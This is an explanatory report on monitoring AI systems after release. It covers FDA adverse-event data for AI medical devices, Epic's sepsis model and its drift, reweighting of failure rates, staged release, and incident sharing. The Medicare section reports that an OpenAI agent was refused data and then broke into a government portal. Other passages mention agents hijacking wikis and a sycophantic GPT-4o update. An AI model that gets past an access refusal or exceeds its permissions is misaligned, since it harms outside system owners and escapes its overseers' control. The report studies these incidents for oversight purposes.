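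Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Hardware has more parts that can break. Its faults are also easier to notice, so the low recall rate is weak evidence that standalone software is safer.

Only 52 of the 903 devices (6%) had any matching report in MAUDE. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice. They matched records by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some, but many recalls seem to have started with information from other sources.

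### What 943 reports contained

Babic and colleagues looked more closely at the reports themselves. Their data cover 823 AI devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Neither is a radiology tool. (The article's text says that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but in its own table the top four types of device account for 82%.)

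As with Tesla's large share of crash reports, this doesn't show that the two products are unusually dangerous. Their makers may report more diligently, and MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device.

Many reports also lacked basic facts:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
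| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The article gives 73% for the second row, but its counts, 610 of 943, make 65%.)

The missing locations are a serious problem. NHTSA opened its Autopilot case because 11 crashes had happened in the same kind of place. If a scan reader failed ten times at one hospital that had just bought a new scanner, ten reports without a location would look like unrelated faults. An investigator would have to search the written descriptions for the hospital's name, which might not be there.

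The categories can also mislead. Companies classified 91% of the events as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report linked the death to the device. By contrast, a system that lets staff monitor patients remotely had only two reports, both classified as malfunctions, but in each case the system had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

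In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. The company filed this as an injury, then found that its analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues consider that classification inaccurate. But the patient depended on both the analyst and the software, so for downstream evaluation this was a failure of the system.

### Why nobody reports a wrong prediction

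The FDA's reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. Unlike a broken implant, which a surgeon can see has failed, an AI system's wrong prediction may not look like a failure.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working correctly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But suppose the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease. The device is badly wrong, but no single healthy patient proves it, so no doctor has an obvious malfunction to report.

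Ten doctors who each see one of these patients will not notice the fault, but it would be easy to find if someone pooled their results. About three of the ten patients would have the disease. If the true chance were 80%, three or fewer would have it in less than one in 1,000 such groups.

Doctors may also stop using an unhelpful tool without telling anyone. Even people whose job is to watch for errors are often unsure whether they have seen one. ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, surveyed 124 people, mostly hospital leaders in areas such as quality and risk. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Some failures that people do recognise also go unreported, as in the crash data.

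### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, apparently without FDA clearance.

Epic's own tests put the sepsis model's AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that the model performed much worse at their own hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from outside tests on 922,754 patients.

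The model had also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so some of the warnings probably came too late to be useful.

Michigan's hospital also provides a documented case of drift. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the hospital switched off the model's alerts in April 2020 because changes in its patients during the Covid-19 pandemic were causing spurious alerts. No test on patients from 2019, however large, could have measured how the model would perform on patients in April 2020.

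Gradual drift is harder to notice than a sudden flood of alerts. If a model that used to catch 60% of sepsis cases now catches 50%, a hospital would need about 190 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. A large hospital might see that many in a month, but one with 20 cases a month would need more than nine months. Hospitals could detect the decline faster by pooling their data, though a serious decline at one hospital might then not show up in the average.

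Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For each, they found the score above which the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
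|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first everywhere, but Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. These are differences between hospitals, not drift over time, but they show why one test before sale can't establish how well such a model will work at each hospital, especially after the hospital has adjusted it.

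The results also depend on what the evaluator counts. Between 13% and 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis at some point, but a high score at a given moment was followed by sepsis within four hours only 2–4% of the time. A nurse who has to respond to each alert would care more about the second figure.

By August 2025, the new, better version had been available for three years. It was being used by 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one, so many patients were still getting the old model's predictions.

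### When treatment changes the outcome

To measure drift, a hospital has to know which predictions were right. This is difficult once doctors have acted on them.

A sepsis model looks less accurate when its alerts help doctors prevent more cases. Suppose a model flags 400 patients, of whom 100 would develop sepsis without early treatment, so its alerts are right 25% of the time. If doctors respond with antibiotics and prevent sepsis in 40 of the 100, the hospital's records will show only 60 cases, and the alerts will seem to be right 15% of the time.

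The definition of sepsis can have the opposite effect. Wong and colleagues counted a case when a patient's organ function worsened around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counted as suspected if staff had ordered a culture of a body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both. If this adds 30 patients whose organs worsened for another reason, the records will show 90 cases out of 400, or 22.5%. This is close to the true 25% only because the two errors nearly cancel out.

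Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates after hospitals introduced the new version. This is only slightly reassuring, because the same hospitals had used the old version's alerts before. The study also found that, depending on the health system, the model's correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. But staff could see the alerts, so part of that lead may be the time they took to respond to them.

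One remedy is to run a model silently at first, recording its scores without showing them to anyone, so that they don't affect how staff treat patients. Wong and colleagues ran the old version silently alongside the new one so they could compare the two on the same patients, but the new version's alerts could still influence what happened to those patients.

A hospital could also show the alerts on a random half of its wards and compare deaths between the halves. Deaths can be counted regardless of who ordered a culture. Some doctors would object to hiding warnings from the other half, but that objection is weaker while nobody knows whether the warnings save lives.

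When software reads scans, the patients without a confirmed diagnosis are mostly those it cleared. Suppose 10,000 scans include 100 cancers and the software flags 80 of them. Biopsies confirm those 80, but unless a radiologist spots the other 20, the hospital's early records will include only the 80, and the software will seem to have found every cancer. A second radiologist could recheck a random sample of the cleared scans, but a sample of 500 would contain only about one missed cancer on average.

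The FDA is funding research into cheaper checks, including $1.29 million for a method in which several language models judge AI-written radiology reports across 1 million exams (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). But comparing reports can't reveal a cancer missing from all of them.

### From a request for comment to hospital monitoring

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, without setting any requirements. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that many devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked what hospitals and companies measure, where they get their data, what should trigger a closer look, and how users' habits affect performance.

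Device makers opposed new AI-specific rules. Their trade groups argued that existing quality-control duties already require companies to monitor their products, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those duties apply to AI, but a company that waits for complaints will miss errors that nobody recognises.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) wanted manufacturers to do more, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on a device's risk. In its letter, the AHA also suggested that report forms record when the patients a device is used on differ from those in its training data. However, MedTech Dive reported that the AHA asked the FDA to focus on diagnosis and treatment rather than clinical decision support. That focus could leave out tools like Epic's sepsis model.

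On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for feedback (FDA, 2026). The paper covers both review before sale and monitoring afterward. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The paper drew more than 500 comments. AI is among the FDA's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), but the agency has not yet turned the discussion into binding rules on monitoring.

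The FDA has, however, started to build a way to collect the evidence. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data, and ECRI will also test selected devices in its laboratory, according to 康 (2026), in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*. Results will appear on public dashboards. Yesil reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the first useful results are probably more than a year away.

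By pooling data, the project could find errors and differences between hospitals that don't show up in individual reports. But hospitals that volunteer may have more staff and better records than other hospitals, and may catch more of a device's mistakes before they affect patients. ECRI would need to recruit small and poorly funded hospitals too, or the dashboards could make the devices look safer than they are in the hospitals least able to check them.

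## How could results from before and after release inform each other?

Once a project like ECRI's has measured how a device performs in hospitals, someone can compare the results with the tests its maker ran before sale. The comparison is most useful if the maker wrote down beforehand what it expected. An authority can then check whether the tests were a good guide to performance in hospitals, and testers can turn unexpected failures into new tests.

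### Turning test results into predictions

Suppose the firm behind the hospital note-taking tool finds before launch that the tool drops a "not" from one test summary in a thousand. The firm could turn this result into a prediction that, in the first six months of hospital use, between 0.5 and 2 drafts in every 1,000 will contain this error and doctors will correct at least 80% of those before signing. An authority could check both parts of the prediction against a sample of recordings and signed notes.

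If the first part is wrong, the firm probably tested on unrepresentative consultations, or the tool has changed since. If only the second part is wrong, the firm misjudged the doctors, and better test recordings won't help. It might instead redesign the screen so that doctors have to confirm allergies separately.

Predictions are harder for general-purpose systems because the developer has to guess what people will use them for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A chatbot company could at least predict what share of conversations will concern health or law, then compare the prediction with its logs after a month.

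### When the overall failure rates disagree

Suppose a health service's chatbot gets ordinary requests, such as questions about opening hours, and high-risk ones, such as questions about chest pain. In this invented example, it fails at the same rate on each kind in tests and in real use, but the mix differs:

| | Failure rate | Share of test requests | Share of real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 90% | 60% |
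| High-risk | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.29%** | **0.86%** |

To get the overall rate, multiply each kind's failure rate by its share of requests and add the results:

overall rate = Σ share × failure rate

The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29% in the test and 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86% in real use. It is about three times as high in real use, although the chatbot is no worse at answering either kind of request.

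A real decline could produce the same overall rate. To tell the two apart, an authority could take a random sample of 10,000 real requests and sort them by kind:

| | If only the mix differs | If the chatbot got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 6,000, with 6 failures | 9,000, with 9 failures |
| High-risk requests | 4,000, with 80 failures | 1,000, with 77 failures |
| Overall failure rate | 0.86% | 0.86% |
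| High-risk failure rate | 2% | 7.7% |

Both changes can happen together. If the authority found the 60/40 mix but an overall rate of 1.2%, the mix would account for 0.57 percentage points of the increase over the test (0.86 − 0.29), and worse performance would account for the other 0.34.

The firm could have made the same correction before launch if it had known the mix of requests in real use. But in a test of 10,000 requests, only 1,000 would have been high-risk, with about 20 failures among them, so its prediction of 0.86% would have had a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points. Testing 5,000 requests of each kind would have reduced the margin to about 0.16 points. Testers should therefore include a larger share of high-risk requests than they expect in real use, then correct for the mix.

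This correction, called reweighting, works only if the categories capture what makes a request difficult. A frightened patient may describe chest pain less clearly than the firm's question writer did, so the failure rate for high-risk requests could rise even if the chatbot and the mix stayed the same. If the firm has kept the version it tested before release, the authority can run both that version and the current one on the original test requests and the real ones. If the old version also does badly on the real requests, the difference comes from the requests. If the old version does well on them and the current version does badly on the original test, the chatbot got worse.

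Sorting errors can also look like a decline in the chatbot's performance. Suppose the authority's software files a quarter of the high-risk requests as ordinary. The "ordinary" pile will then contain 7,000 requests and 26 failures, a rate of 0.37% instead of 0.1%. People need to check a sample of the sorting before anyone accuses the firm of making its chatbot worse.

### Turning incidents into tests

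NIST has tested commercial face-recognition software since 2000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it tested how well products on the market recognised people in masks. According to Omaar in *The United States Should Seize the Global AI Stage in California*, some products that worked well on bare faces did not adapt well to masks. Omaar wants AI safety institutes to track failures in real use and choose their tests based on those failures.

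A tester who learns that the hospital tool reversed a penicillin warning should add more than that one sentence to the test set, because the firm could correct that sentence without fixing the underlying fault. The tester could write several hundred variants with other drugs, accents and ways of saying that a patient can't take a drug. Some should describe patients who do tolerate the drug, so that a tool can't pass by adding "not" everywhere.

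A test set made from reported incidents can show whether a known fault has returned, but not how often the system fails in real use.

Testers also need to know what caused an incident. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents but doesn't specifically require them to report what they find. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for more structured reports.

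### Proposals for sharing data

Someone has to supply data on the real mix of requests and the record of failures. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) want governments to link three kinds of information: which products and industries use a model, what people do with those products, and what harm follows. They suggest that governments start by asking for data such as the number of users, the volume of requests in each industry, and the purposes of those requests.

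No single company has all of this. In the running example, the AI company knows which firms license its model, the software firm knows how many consultations its tool has recorded, and the hospital knows which patients had a bad reaction. If a developer publishes a model's weights, even the usage data may be spread across many companies running their own copies.

Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI. They also suggest extending the safety institutes' voluntary testing agreements to cover post-release data. That would be quicker than passing a law, but the least cooperative companies would supply the least data, and those might be the companies governments are most worried about.

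Another suggestion is to collect reports of AI incidents from different sectors' regulators in one place. If a medical regulator hears that an AI tool reversed an allergy warning, and a benefits regulator hears that another tool reversed a work record, neither has much reason to suspect the language model that both tools use. A safety institute that saw both reports could test the model for the shared fault. The regulators could get the hospital's and benefits office's records, which an institute usually has no power to demand. This is a practical argument for the joint work that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2024.

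### Releasing a system in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a system to a small share of users and expands access only if the system meets conditions set in advance. The chatbot in the earlier example gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations and would have 10 million conversations a day. If the company first releases it for 1% of conversations, it should expect about seven failures in the first week, and the chance of no failures is only about 0.1%. A full release would cause about 700 failures in that week.

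A company will find a fault only if somebody recognises the failures it causes. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small number of users but mainly learned that they liked it. Before the first stage of a release, an authority could ask the company for its conditions in writing, including what it will measure and what result would make it stop.

Early users in a staged release may differ from later ones, in which case the company has to reweight the results. Staging also gives little protection against someone who wants to build a weapon, since that person needs access only once.

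### Starting from the setting

Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCLE*, propose a way to plan evaluation around a stated setting from the beginning. Their framework has six stages, which they illustrate with a chatbot for schools:

1. **Contextualize:** teachers, school leaders and the community say what they want to know. They might worry that teachers and students will let the chatbot make their decisions.
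2. **Identify:** evaluators turn this worry into something they can observe, such as whether teachers review the quizzes that the chatbot writes.
3. **Represent:** a varied group of teachers tries the chatbot in realistic conditions. Evaluators can also recruit people who don't use AI, so that enthusiasts don't dominate the results.
4. **Compare:** evaluators combine transcripts, quiz results and automated tests to see how often teachers rely on the chatbot too much.
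5. **Learn:** they discuss the findings with the schools in plain language.
6. **Extend:** schools continue to monitor the same behaviour, and the results help evaluators design the next round of tests.

All six stages address the same question, so results from before and after launch are easier to compare. If teachers reviewed 90% of quizzes in the trial but only 50% a year later, the school would know that the trial had overestimated how often teachers would review them. A benchmark of the chatbot's knowledge would not have produced a figure to compare with the later one.

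Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this is slower and more expensive than running automated tests, and that many teams may not be able to do it alone. They suggest shared libraries of measures, which would also help an authority compare schools. The classroom example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that the framework predicts harm better than cheaper methods.

### Where should the effort go?

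Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants safety institutes to shift their attention to released systems. The article followed the veto of SB 1047, a California safety bill that Omaar criticised for identifying risky systems only from assessments before deployment. In Omaar's proposal, institutes would supply the evidence, and regulators and policymakers would decide where people may use AI. Omaar concedes that the face-mask test was still a technical assessment, and wants institutes to also examine how people understand and trust AI output.

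American officials have since moved somewhat in this direction. NIST called monitoring after release "a crucial practice" when it announced Rao and colleagues' report. But the report described the difficulties of monitoring and did not evaluate any product.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also criticised the focus on testing models, but it wanted a legal power to block unsafe releases. Such a power matters when a test before release finds a clear danger and the developer wants to release the system anyway.

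CFG argues that even that power would come too late for the gravest dangers, because a model can get out before its planned release, as Meta's LLaMA did. It also blames competition for unsafe decisions, such as when Uber engineers disabled an emergency brake before a fatal crash in 2018 because they worried that their car would look worse than competitors' cars. CFG wants countries to cooperate so that they have less reason to race. It also wants developers of risky systems to provide safety guarantees before they start building, although it is hard to judge the danger of a system that doesn't exist yet.

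These positions conflict less when applied to particular harms. Omaar's approach suits a chatbot that misstates a shop's refund policy, because people can tolerate some of these failures while evidence accumulates. CFG's concern about timing is more convincing for a system that could help someone make a pathogen. A power to block releases would be most useful for products like the hospital tool, if a test showed that it regularly reversed allergy warnings and the firm still wanted to sell it.

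An authority that blocks releases never sees how the blocked products would have performed, so it can't easily tell if its test is too strict. Where people can catch and correct the potential harms, it could allow small, closely supervised trials of some products that narrowly failed. If these products cause no more harm than the ones that passed, the authority could relax the test.

### Agents that act across many services

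An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision, such as searching websites, running code or paying for goods. Small error rates add up over many actions. If an agent takes 200 actions per task and makes a serious mistake in one action in 10,000, about 2% of its tasks will include a serious mistake.

Agents can also perform very differently in a new setting. Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its offices. Claude did badly in the first trial and much better in the second, which used improved models and tools. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the same improved system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A prediction based on the second office trial would have been badly wrong.

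It can be hard to find out who should have prevented a failure. Suppose an agent books a flight on the wrong date. One company trained the model, another built the agent, a third runs the flight-search tool, and the customer wrote the instructions. Each may have only part of the record. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem" and note that the makers of tools often fall outside the AI Act's main categories. They propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information already produced under the Act. Stein and colleagues suggest giving agents identifiers that show which developer is responsible. If each company's logs included the same identifier, an investigator could put the agent's actions in order.

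### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The agent had a research task on medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

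The agent was not a released product. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in "internal training and evaluation", and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It had no outside deployer to monitor it, and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had never chosen to use it. Pre-deployment testing normally exposes only the testers to a system's failures, but an agent with internet access can harm outsiders before its release.

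The news took three months to reach the top of the Australian government:

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute knew | 9 days |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government then disclosed the breach and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

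Staged release would not have prevented the breach, because it happened before any release. OpenAI found it in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which is as much exposure as many released products get. If an agent broke into an outside system once in 100 million runs, a billion runs would produce about ten breaches. A company would need to monitor its training runs as carefully as its public products, or keep agents off the internet during training.

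Outsiders' records can help reveal incidents that a company misses or keeps quiet. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers traced OpenAI agents through about 30 edits to a teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. These sites, like the cameras on Austin's school buses, kept evidence that the company did not control.

OpenAI also knew about agents that had hijacked a German wiki but chose not to tell the public, because the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company added that standards for sharing such incidents were overdue. If companies disclose only new kinds of incident, outsiders can learn what agents might do but can't count how often they do it, or tell whether a fix has worked.

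According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when it arrived. The AI Act gives providers of the most capable models 15 days to report serious incidents, and two days for the most severe. No American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and will require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). A reporting deadline could shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, and a staffed contact point could shorten the last nine days. Neither would shorten the first 54 days much unless companies also had to look for incidents.

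Testers could turn the breach into a new test by building an offline copy of the portal with the same weakness. They could give an agent a research task that it can't complete with the public data and count how often it tries to break in after the server refuses access. Repeating the test with other kinds of website would show whether a fix works beyond the Medicare case.

Regulators would need people who can do such work. At the end of 2025, the AI Office had 125 staff across six units, not all of which enforce the AI Act. METR, which concentrates on agents, had 30 staff. The Office paid its senior technical staff $52,000–109,000 a year, compared with $200,000–340,000 for technical jobs at METR. It also had no clear plan to get the computing power evaluations need, while the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have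 continuing access to information about how agents behave, because the Act relies mostly on reports made before a product reaches the market.

California and New York have laws that assign duties to large developers, regardless of a system's intended use. These laws fit the Medicare case better than rules for deployers do, because OpenAI was running the agent itself. But they might not cover a smaller company with an equally capable agent.

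### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

To reweight the health chatbot's results, an authority needs only four numbers from the company, not a copy of every conversation: the number of requests and the number of failures for each kind of request. Somebody still has to read a sample of conversations to check that the requests were sorted correctly. The company could remove names first, or users could volunteer their conversations, although people would probably hold back the most embarrassing ones.

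In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. They mention the option of restricting usage monitoring to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would protect ordinary users, but it would miss most of the conversations in which a chatbot might harm somebody's mental health. For those conversations, studies done with users' consent seem a better compromise than routine access.

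Usage figures broken down by industry may show competitors where to find customers. An authority could receive them in confidence and publish totals later, but Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality has created conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries. Publishing incident reports carries a different risk, because a detailed account of the Medicare weakness would have helped other attackers. The agency could fix the weakness before publishing the details.

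Companies will also adapt to whatever an authority measures. If it penalises wrong predictions, they will make vague ones, such as "fewer than 5% of answers will be wrong". The authority could ask for a range and compare its width with the ranges predicted for similar products. If it penalises every reported incident, the companies that look hardest for failures will be penalised most, so penalising late or missing reports makes more sense.

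A company can also manipulate reweighting. Suppose the health chatbot has got worse and now fails on 3% of high-risk requests, or 120 of 4,000. If the company moves 2,000 ordinary requests, with two failures, into the high-risk category, it can report 122 failures in 6,000, or about 2%, the same rate as before release. The rate for the remaining ordinary requests is still 0.1%, so a real decline looks like a change in the mix of requests. The authority can prevent this by fixing the definitions before release and sorting a random sample of requests itself.
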